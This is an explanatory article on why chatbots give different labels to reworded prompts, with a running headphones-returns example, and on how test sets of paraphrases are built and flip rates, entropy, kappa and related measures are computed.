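# Why chatbots change their answers when a question is slightly reworded, and how this is measured

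## From a user's message to a label that can flip

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots sometimes give different answers to two questions that any reader would take to mean the same thing. Researchers have studied this effect in dialogue systems since at least 2018.

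Suppose an electronics shop has a chatbot on its website. One customer types "Can I return headphones if I've opened the box?" and gets a reply that begins "Yes, within 30 days". Another types "Can I return headphones once the box is open?" and is told that the shop does not take back opened headphones for hygiene reasons. Both customers asked the same thing, and the shop has only one returns policy, so at least one of them got a wrong answer.

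An *edit* is a small change to a prompt (the text that goes into the model), such as a typo, a new format or a paraphrase, that should not change its meaning. The *label* is the category someone assigns to the reply: yes or no, correct or incorrect, refuse or comply. A *flip* is a change of label between the replies to two prompts with the same meaning. The word also covers a change of label between two runs of the same prompt, which has separate causes.

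### From the message to the reply

The shop has written a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before each customer's message and that customers don't see. Here it presumably contains the returns policy. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, reports that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The two customers' inputs are therefore identical except for a few words near the end.

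A program called a tokenizer then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The list for OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 entries. The model receives only these numbers. GPT-4o's tokenizer treats "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence as one token but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into two. A typo tends to break a familiar word into several unusual fragments. As a result, two messages that look nearly alike on the screen can become quite different strings of numbers.

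From that string the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

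Next, a decoding rule picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Most chat products sample, because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by τ before applying softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero". In theory, greedy decoding returns exactly the same string whenever the input is the same, but real services do not always do so.

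The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position, until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early choice constrains the rest. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that after the first customer's question, "Yes" has a probability of 0.50 as the opening word and "Unfortunately" 0.47, and that after the second customer's question the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.49. Greedy decoding will start the first reply with "Yes" and the second with "Unfortunately", and each reply will continue accordingly. Whether a small edit can change the opening word depends a lot on the margin, the gap between the scores of the first and second choice. Reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long intermediate text before they answer,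 so the decisive token may come much later than the first word.

### From the reply to the label

What the customer has at this point is a paragraph of text, and a paragraph is not yet a label. Older language classifiers had no such gap. A model like BERT, which Google released in 2018, can have a final layer with one output for each permitted class, so that it returns a probability for "yes" and one for "no" and has no way to return anything else. A chatbot is a classifier only indirectly. It generates text, and something outside it decides which class the text belongs to. If *x* is the full input and *L* the procedure that assigns labels, the probability of a yes is

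*P*(yes | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*), summed over all replies *r* for which *L*(*r*) = yes

and the probability of a single reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. An edit changes *x*, and through *x* the probabilities. But *L* can produce a flip too, if it assigns different labels to two replies that tell the customer the same thing.

A reply can be labelled by a person, by a parser (a short program that searches for a pattern such as the word "yes" or a letter in brackets), or by a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and names the category. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, point out that parsers often go wrong because every model has its own style of answering, and that judge models are more flexible but costly and hard to reproduce. Some replies are hard to label by any of these methods. If the shop's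 chatbot writes "Usually, as long as the ear pads are still sealed", the reply is neither a yes nor a no, and forcing it into either category creates a disagreement that the customers might never notice. Wang and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty in multiple-choice tests by adding labels for "no correct answer", "refusal" and "I do not know".

A shortcut is to ignore the reply and look only at the probabilities for its first token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability that the next word is "positive" with the probability that it is "negative". The method takes little compute, and many benchmarks have used it, but it can mislead badly with chatbots. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of the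 reply "A possible answer could be C", where the first token would be counted as option A even though the answer given is C.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the option with the highest first-token probability differs from the option in a model's written answer. They gave four open chat models the questions of MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, and told the models to reply with a single letter. The two options differed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first-token probability and 50.8% when scored by written answer. When the researchers put typos and swapped words into the questions, the written answers of three of the four models changed less than their first-token answers. For Mistral, where the two methods mostly agreed, there was little difference. *My Answer is C* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and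 added that first-token scoring is especially doubtful on sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse. All of these are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The problem is not limited to those models, though, because two teams can put the same questions to the same chatbot and count different numbers of flips if they read the labels in different ways.

### Kinds of edit

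The headphones question can change in many small ways. The table applies one edit of each common kind to the first customer's wording.

| Kind of edit | Edited question | Is the meaning the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Can I retrun headphones if I've opened the box? | Yes |
| Punctuation and format | can i return headphones if i've opened the box | Yes |
| Word choice | Can I send back headphones if I've unsealed the box? | Probably; "exchange" in place of "return" would change it |
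| Sentence structure | If I've opened the box, can I return headphones? | Yes, though other rearrangements can change who does what |
| Tone | I'm really upset about this. Can I return headphones if I've opened the box? | Disputable |

Edits of the first two kinds are the least open to dispute, and they can still change an answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, lists twelve cases from a set of multiple-choice science questions in which a harmless-looking change turned a right answer into a wrong one. Doubling a few spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed a model's top choice from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Changing another question to "Whaft best describeSS skin?" moved the top choice from "flexible" to "brittle". Tran altered only the questions, not the answer choices. The twelve cases are hand-picked, so they show that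 such flips occur but not how common they are.

Tran also checked how well the edits preserve meaning by having a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts. It judged the meaning to be the same in every pair from the formatting family, and in 74% of pairs from a word-level family that mixes typos, dropped words and synonyms. Edits that put a persona or an emotional plea in front of the question scored low, and Tran thinks the judge had reason to treat those as changed messages. Character substitutions, such as look-alike letters from other alphabets, also scored low, although people can read them without trouble. Those scores probably reflect the judge's limitations more than a change in meaning, since the judge is itself a language model and receives the same broken tokens. The results are a rough guide because they come from only six source texts.

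Whether a synonym preserves a sentence's meaning depends on the context. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, give "She purchased a bicycle" as a paraphrase of "She bought a bike", but warn that a substitute that fits one sense of a word may not fit another. Changing a sentence's structure can also change its meaning. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" differs in meaning from the similar-looking "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", because the names stay in the same order. Both pairs come from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Beyond Accuracy* introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one behaviour at a time.

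It is harder to tell whether a change of tone keeps a message's meaning, because that depends on what the label is for. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a study of 11 classification tasks in which Salinas and colleagues found that even a polite phrase or some extra whitespace could change a model's predictions. Politeness has no bearing on a returns policy, so a flip there is plainly a fault. But in a message about chest pain, distress may be part of the evidence.

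### Same meaning, same label

This testing is based on the expectation that replies to two prompts with the same meaning should get the same label. *Position* (2026) calls more generally for the same output under any change of input that preserves meaning. It extends this requirement to irrelevant facts about the user and misleading cues in the prompt, and adds that current models often fail to meet it.

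This demand alone is too easy to satisfy, because a chatbot that answered "no" to every question would never flip. A change in meaning should therefore change the label too, as when the customer asks about headphones in an *unopened* box, though many changes in meaning have no bearing on the label. CheckList tests both cases. Its invariance tests require the label to stay the same. One replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, which changes the country but not how friendly the tweet is. Its directional tests require the output to move in a stated direction or to a stated label. One takes two matching questions about population and changes the country in only one of them, after which a classifier should no longer label them duplicates.

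Niu and Bansal called the two failures *over-sensitivity*, which is changing the answer when the meaning has not changed, and *over-stability*, which is keeping the answer when the meaning has changed. They tested for both with "adversarial strategies", a term from research on inputs built to fool a model. One of their systems gave technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, and they scored it on how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in human replies. Automatically paraphrasing the user's messages cut the score from 5.94 to 4.25. Negating the main verb should have produced very different replies, but it barely changed the score, to 6.06. A second system, DynoNet, seemed robust, but tests with random words showed that the language had no effect on it, apart from the names of the items under discussion.

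Both failures can occur in one model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, after training them to recognise duplicate questions. On pairs like the one about Anna and Benjamin, where the active and passive versions mean the same thing, BERT failed 65.8% of the time and RoBERTa 98.6%. On pairs like the one about Danielle and Alyssa, where the two versions mean different things, the failure rates were 97.4% and 100%. These models are long out of date, but the result still shows why a low count of flips is poor evidence of understanding until someone has also tested edits that should change the answer.

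### Where a flip does harm

Variation in a chatbot's output is often welcome. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to what would count as a meaningful difference between two replies. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, and a model can reasonably switch among them. If the request is for a joke, telling the same knock-knock joke every time is a fault. Real differences are also harder to distinguish from cosmetic ones in creative work. Volunteers who compared pairs of replies agreed 99% of the time on whether the replies differed for questions with a single right answer, and 74% of the time for creative writing.

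*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes factual matters, where the wording of an answer may vary as long as its content does not, from safety matters, where any departure from the prescribed behaviour counts as a failure. This distinction suits the shop's case. Both standards may apply to one reply: a chatbot asked how to manage severe chronic pain should offer a range of treatments but be consistent about which doses are dangerous.

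A flip could do the most harm in medical triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the UK work through written medical scenarios, most of them with help from a chatbot. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The models dated from 2024, and one pair of conversations is not enough to tell whether the wording or chance in the choice of tokens caused the difference. But the public can now get triage advice directly from ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026 that recommends how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes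 that advice with too little urgency can delay life-saving treatment, whereas advice with too much mainly adds to the load on health services. It also cites earlier findings that mentioning reassurance from family or friends can make a model's advice less urgent.

In content moderation, the harm is partly unfairness. If a model removes one comment but allows its paraphrase, it treats two users who wrote the same thing differently, and anyone who notices has learned a way around the rule. In surveys of models' opinions, the problem is validity. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Haller and colleagues reworded statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, and found that some paraphrases switched a model's answer between agreement and disagreement. If a researcher tests each statement in only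 one wording, the political position they report for the model may partly reflect that wording.

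## Building reworded test sets and counting flips

One pair of messages about headphones can show that a chatbot flips, but not how often. To measure how often, a researcher needs many questions, several wordings of each, and good reason to think that all the wordings of a question mean the same thing. Most teams start from a benchmark, a published set of questions with agreed answers, and use software to write the extra wordings.

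### Writing the variants

The simplest method is to edit the text by a rule, such as doubling some of the spaces, dropping the apostrophes or swapping two neighbouring letters. Rules are easy to run and inspect, but teams tend to write their own, so "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. Tran built the perturber catalogue to remove this confusion. The software takes a text, the name of an edit, any settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices), applies that one edit and returns the result. It doesn't run a chatbot or count flips. For the rule-based edits, the same inputs always give the same output, so a second team can rebuild a test set exactly.

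Researchers combine edits by applying one to the output of another, and the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while deleting the space first gives "Helloworld". Tokenizers may split those two strings differently, so a full description of the test includes the order of the edits.

Rules are less good at rewording a whole sentence, so most teams ask a language model to do it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a prompt requesting five paraphrases of each question, "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". Negation is an obvious place for a paraphrase to go wrong. When Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) screened reworded questions about chest X-rays for *PSF-Med*, their judge model rejected 93.3% of those that used negation.

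A paraphrasing model can also fail by changing too little. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several models' paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning in 98.7% of its paraphrases, but many were close to copies, and their average diversity score was 0.48. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures, keeping the meaning 96.4% of the time with a diversity score of 0.88. However, DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, so its 96.4% is partly a self-assessment.

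Near-copies of the original question lower the flip rate but reveal little about the effect of paraphrasing, so many teams discard them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of 80% word overlap. A filter like this would remove nearly every typo and formatting change, so the resulting flip rate measures only the effect of substantial rewording.

### Checking that the meaning survived

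The strictest common check is entailment in both directions. One statement entails another if anybody who accepts the first must accept the second. Two yes/no questions pass if a yes to either one implies a yes to the other. For example, a yes to "Can I return any item if I've opened the box?" implies a yes to "Can I return headphones if I've opened the box?", but a yes about headphones doesn't settle the question about other items. The pair therefore doesn't belong in the test set. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the same idea by keeping a paraphrase only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray.

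Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, used a looser standard, accepting an edit if the expected answer stayed the same and the edit removed nothing a reader would need to find it. That is reasonable for typos and split words, which rarely change a question's meaning. It would be much too loose for free paraphrases of yes/no questions, because two unrelated yes/no questions have the same answer about half the time.

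Their judge model, GPT-5, rejected only five of the 2,400 edited questions it examined. In those five, the edit had damaged a few critical characters, for instance by splitting the phrase "greater than" or by deleting an "of" or a "to" that related two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with one another 89% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. The judge therefore rejected about 0.2% of edits but disagreed with the experts on 6%. If both figures refer to the same pass-or-fail decision, most of the disagreements must be edits that the experts rejected and the judge passed, and the true share of damaged questions is probably several per cent.

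Judges can be lenient with paraphrases too. Tran's judge rated a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning as "What is the capital of France". Tran added two safeguards. One was a control group of edits that do change the content, such as hidden instructions. The judge rated these as having the same meaning only 15% of the time on average, against 67% for edits meant to preserve meaning, so it could at least distinguish the two groups. The other was edit distance, which measures how many characters changed, because a "same meaning" verdict means little if the text has barely changed.

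Some faults are found only when people read the paraphrases. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 model-written paraphrases. Six stopped in the middle of a sentence and eight were identical to the original. A few included part of the solution. In one, the original question described someone with five pen pals who stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". Truncated questions can cause flips that have nothing to do with wording, and simplified ones can turn a wrong answer into a right one because they are easier.

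Opinion questions have no correct answer to check against, and small shifts of scope matter more. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, excludes pairs that differ by any wording change on a fixed list, such as "everyone" in place of "citizens" or "necessary" in place of "should", leaving 89 of 108 pairs. The list was ready before any model's results came in. This is good practice, because a researcher who decides afterwards which paraphrases were unfair can remove inconvenient flips. The benchmark also reports scores for all 108 pairs.

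### Flips that the test set creates

If a faulty paraphrase gets through these checks, the researcher counts a flip even though the model was right to change its answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B paraphrase questions from the benchmark HotpotQA in two batches. For one batch, they showed it the correct answer and told it to write only paraphrases that the same answer would fit. In the other batch, which it wrote without seeing the answer, "What nationality was Person X?" (correct answer "American") became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?"

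They then gave the questions to a smaller Llama model that could look up passages from Wikipedia. The model's answer exactly matched the correct one on 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of the paraphrases written with the answer in view and 27.4% of those written without it. Using only the last batch would have suggested that rewording cuts the system's accuracy by about a quarter. However, a paraphraser that knows the answer may add hints, which would make the 36.4% too high. The researchers saw no paraphrase that included the answer itself, but subtler hints are harder to rule out.

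Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases has a noticeable effect. Let *e* be the share of variants whose meaning has changed unnoticed, *g* the share of those on which the label changes, and *f* the flip rate on sound variants. The researcher will observe

flip rate per variant = (1 − *e*) *f* + *e g*

If *e* is 3%, *g* is one half and *f* is 5%, the observed rate is 6.35%, and nearly a quarter of the flips are false. The distortion is larger when the researcher counts questions with at least one flip. With ten variants per question, a perfectly stable model would appear to flip on 14% of questions. An error rate of 3% is reasonable to assume. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group as *Same Question, Different Answers*, reports that human labelers disagreed with the automatic checks on 2% to 3% of 1,072 pairs.

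It makes sense to check the flips first, because faulty variants are more common among them than in the test set as a whole. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is an extreme example from before the chatbot era. It used programs to search for edits that fool a model, and for most search methods, more than 85% of the apparent successes did not survive screening. Many of the rejected edits failed to fool other models, but some had changed the meaning or left the annotators unable to agree on a label.

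### Five ways to count

Suppose the shop tests ten wordings of the headphones question, including the original, and the chatbot answers yes to eight and no to two. At least five ways to measure how unstable it is on this question are in common use. In the table, *n* is the number of wordings, *n*ᵧ the number that received label *y*, *p*ᵧ = *n*ᵧ/*n* their share, and *C* the number of possible labels.

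| Measure | Formula | Eight yes, two no |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the original wording | share of the other *n* − 1 wordings whose label differs from the original's | 2/9 = 0.22 if the original got a yes; 8/9 = 0.89 if it got a no |
| At least one flip | 1 if the labels are not all the same, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 1 − Σ *n*ᵧ(*n*ᵧ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)] | 16/45 = 0.36 |
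| Majority share | largest *n*ᵧ / *n* | 0.8 |
| Normalised entropy | −Σ *p*ᵧ ln *p*ᵧ / ln *C* | 0.72 |

Averaging any of these measures over all the questions gives a figure for the whole test. For the second measure, that figure is the share of questions with at least one flip.

Disagreement with the original is a natural measure when one wording has a special status, such as the official text of a hospital checklist. Otherwise it is awkward, because the result depends heavily on which wording came first. Pairwise disagreement treats all wordings alike. Ten wordings form 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of them combine a yes with a no. The result, 16/45, is the chance that two customers who pick different wordings at random get different answers. This is probably the easiest of the five measures to explain to a shopkeeper.

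Majority share is simple but tends to be higher with fewer wordings. If a model is equally likely to say yes or no, the expected share is 0.75 with two wordings and approaches 0.5 as the number grows. Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the labels, from 0 when every wording gets the same label to 1 when all the labels are equally common. Here it is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) / ln 2 = 0.72. Dividing by ln *C* keeps the maximum at 1, but an even split between two labels then scores 1.0 on a test with two possible labels and 0.26 on a test with fourteen, so comparing entropies between tests with different numbers of labels is risky.

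Different measures can still rank models in the same order. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that pairwise disagreement correlated at 0.94 with their own flip rate on 500 of their X-ray questions, and that the ranking of the models did not change. But values from different measures can't be compared directly, and papers can be unclear about which measure they report. *PSF-Med* defines its flip rate as the share of questions with at least one flip, but the caption of its main results table describes the figures as "per-paraphrase flip rates".

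Two further measures adjust for how often the model is right. Romanou and colleagues label each reply correct or incorrect and split the variance of those labels into variance between questions and variance within them. If a share *p* of the wordings of a question get a correct answer, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 in the shop's case. Their brittleness score is the within-question variance, added up over their benchmarks, divided by the total variance. But the total shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a within-question variance of 0.01 is 4% of the total for a model that is right half the time and 21% for one that is right 95% of the time.

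Fleiss' kappa, an older statistic for agreement among human raters, has a similar property. It is (*A* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ), where *A* is the observed agreement between pairs and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. When 95% of answers are correct, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so a model whose answers agree 92% of the time has a kappa of only 0.16. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which tested 12 prompt templates, reports both kappa and "perfect agreement", the share of questions on which all 12 gave the same result. Perfect agreement is one minus the share of questions with at least one flip, and is easier to interpret than kappa.

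### Why the number of wordings matters

The more wordings a test includes, the more likely a question is to flip at least once. If each variant independently flips with probability *f*, the chance of at least one flip among *n* variants is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.05, this is 5% for one variant, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. Two teams testing the same model could therefore report that 23% or 79% of questions flip, depending on whether they used five variants or thirty. This percentage can't be interpreted without the number of variants.

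It would be convenient to convert one figure into the other with this formula, but real flips are not independent. They cluster on questions where the model's margin is small, while other questions never flip. Yu and colleagues trained a model to write paraphrases that cause errors and tried it on GPT-5, released in August 2025. On questions from the SimpleQuestions benchmark that GPT-5 had answered correctly in the original wording, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time. With five, at least one did so 26.0% of the time. Independence would have predicted 41%. (The rates are high because the paraphraser had learned to find failures. The comparison between one and five is the useful part here.)

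Faghih and colleagues offer a cleaner way to compare test sets of different sizes. They define Access@*k* as the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen wordings gets a correct answer, and Reliable@*k* as the chance that all *k* do. If *c* of *m* tested wordings got a correct answer, unbiased estimates for any *k* up to *m* are

Access@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Reliable@*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

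where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the chance that *k* wordings produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Suppose that yes is the correct answer to the headphones question, so *c* = 8 and *m* = 10. The chance of a mixture is 1 for all ten wordings, 0.78 for five and 0.36 for two. The last figure is the pairwise disagreement again. Pairwise disagreement is simply the at-least-one measure for two wordings, which is why its expected value does not climb as a researcher adds more.

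### Level accuracy and moving answers

Many studies report only average accuracy before and after an edit, which can hide how many answers changed. If a share *a* of answers go from right to wrong and a share *b* go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by *b* − *a*, but the share of answers that changed is at least *a* + *b*. When *a* and *b* are similar, accuracy barely changes, even if many answers did.

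*SecJev* (2026) shows that accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. It presents a family of language models adapted to choose among fixed options in computer-security tasks, such as deciding whether network traffic is malicious. The researchers reworded 1,400 questions once each. After the rewording, the largest model got 25 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 24 right that it had got wrong. Its accuracy went from 90.71% to 90.64%, a net loss of one question, although 50 of its answers changed. The fiftieth went from one wrong answer to another, which a count based on correctness would miss. On one task with 100 questions, detecting manipulated messages between vehicles, 23 answers changed and accuracy moved by one percentage point.

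The choice of denominator matters here too. Some studies count only the questions that a model got right in the original wording. By that count, the largest *SecJev* model failed on 25 of 1,270 questions, or 2.0%. On the full set of 1,400 pairs, it changed its answer 3.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points.

The same pattern appears with smaller edits. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", in 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions, but around fifty answers changed for each model.

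Average accuracy over many wordings doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question, since two models can reach the same average in different ways. On MMLU, Faghih and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other across wordings. Llama 3 was ahead by 10.0 points on getting all of five wordings right, but behind by 9.3 points on getting at least one of five right. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, which model was better depended on the measure in 53%. A person who can rephrase a question and recognise a good answer might prefer Llama 3.1. A shop whose customers each ask once and act on the reply would want a model that gets all the wordings right.

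### Sensitivity and consistency

All these counts apply to one question at a time. A developer may also want to know whether rewording affects similar questions in similar ways, since that would suggest a single, fixable fault in the prompt. Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures for this in *What Did I Do Wrong?*. They reworded the instructions to the model but not the texts it had to classify, so their test is closer to a shop rewriting its system prompt than to customers phrasing a question differently.

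Their first measure, sensitivity, is the normalised entropy described above. For each text *x*, they average the model's predictions over *Q* wordings of the instructions to get a distribution *p*(*y* | *x*) over the labels. They then average the entropy of that distribution over all the texts. This measure doesn't require the correct labels. They set *Q* to 30, including the original wording, after finding that more wordings made little difference.

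The second measure, consistency, compares two texts *x* and *x*′ that belong to the same true class:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*′)|

The part after the minus sign is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. If the model answers "yes" eight times in ten for one text and five times in ten for another, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 and the consistency is 0.7. The reported consistency is the average over all pairs of texts within a class. Unlike sensitivity, it requires the correct labels, because they are used to group the texts by class.

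Sensitivity and consistency can differ completely. A model that always gives the same label has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, while one that guesses at random scores near 1 on both. In the experiments, the correlation between the two was −0.03, excluding cases with sensitivity below 0.05. High sensitivity with high consistency suggests a problem with the prompt, because rewording causes the same mistakes across the class. If sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the model may be handling the class itself badly.

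Errica and colleagues tested four models dating from December 2023 to August 2024: Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They set the temperature to zero and used five English datasets. In TREC, the model sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. In CommitmentBank (CB) and RTE, it judges how one statement bears on another. In DBPedia, it sorts encyclopedia-style texts by subject, and in Web of Science, it sorts academic texts by field. The study used three prompt styles: a task description alone, the description with a definition of each class, and the description with one example per class. The table gives the sensitivities of the two open models for the first and third styles.

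| Dataset | Classes | Llama 3, no example | Llama 3, one example per class | Mixtral, no example | Mixtral, one example per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 0.127 | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| CB | 3 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| RTE | 2 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.195 | 0.046 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| Web of Science | 7 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.112 | 0.142 |

One example per class lowered sensitivity in seven of the ten comparisons. One of the largest drops was Llama 3's on RTE, from 0.157 to 0.048. If every unstable text split eight to two, like the headphones question, that drop would mean the share of unstable texts fell from about 22% to about 7%. Llama 3's accuracy on RTE also rose from 57% to 82%, and its consistency from 0.70 to 0.76. GPT-4o with one example per class performed very well on every dataset.

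Definitions helped less reliably. They cut Mixtral's sensitivity on CB from 0.203 to 0.013, but raised Llama 3's on RTE from 0.157 to 0.213. Low sensitivity is also not enough on its own. On Web of Science, Llama 3's sensitivity was only 0.043, but its consistency was 0.48 and its accuracy 63%, so its answers were steady but many were wrong.

The way the test set was built weakens the RTE result. The original instruction asks the model to choose between two classes, depending on whether the first statement entails the second. Several of the rephrasings that Errica and colleagues print ask for a choice among three, by separating contradiction from neutrality. The rest of the prompt still listed the permitted classes, so these rephrasings contradicted the list and were no longer equivalent to the original instruction. The resulting confusion probably accounts for some of the 0.157. The accuracy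 of 57%, not far above guessing, fits that explanation. So does the improvement when the prompt includes an example of each class, since the examples show the model which labels are allowed.

The measures helped the researchers find faults. When they sorted the TREC questions by Llama 3's sensitivity, the top ten all asked for a date, such as "When was Hiroshima bombed?" The model was inconsistent about whether a date is a number, which is how TREC classifies it, so they added a sentence to the prompt saying that it is. Across the ten questions and 30 wordings, correct predictions rose from 152 of 300 to 259. Looking for low consistency also revealed a problem with questions about colours. Llama 3 put "What color is indigo?" in the wrong class under all 30 wordings, and adding another sentence to the prompt made all 30 correct. The researchers wrote both sentences after looking at the questions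 they fixed, so the gains may not carry over in full to new questions.

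## Flips that the rewording did not cause

A flip between two wordings is evidence about wording only if the label would have stayed the same without the edit, and often it would have changed anyway. Suppose the shop's chatbot samples its replies using the invented probabilities from earlier. With the first customer, "Yes" has a probability of 0.50 and "Unfortunately" 0.47. With the second, "Yes" has 0.47 and "Unfortunately" 0.49. If each customer asks once, the chance that one gets a "Yes" and the other an "Unfortunately" is 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.47 × 0.47, or about 47%. If the first customer asks twice in the same words, the chance of getting one of each is 2 × 0.50 × 0.47, which is also 47%. A researcher who ran each wording once would see frequent flips, even though the rewording contributed almost nothing to them.

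*Rerun noise* means label changes that appear when an identical prompt is run again. Random sampling and the arithmetic on the server can cause it by changing the reply. The parser and the judge model can also change the label even when the content of the reply stays the same.

### Random sampling

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often the labels on a model's replies change when the prompt stays the same. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

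The 20 labels were not all the same for 18.4% of requests with Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% with Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% with Llama 3.1 8B and 27.7% with Qwen 3 8B. Larsen also gives each request a Safety Stability Index, which is the majority share from the previous section, calculated over its 20 labels. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, so that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree. Only 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable, so in most of the requests that flipped, at least 16 labels still agreed.

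Pooling the temperatures mixes two effects, because changing the temperature alters the probabilities while changing the seed alters only the draw. The next table separates them by giving the share of requests with at least one flip among the five runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
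| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

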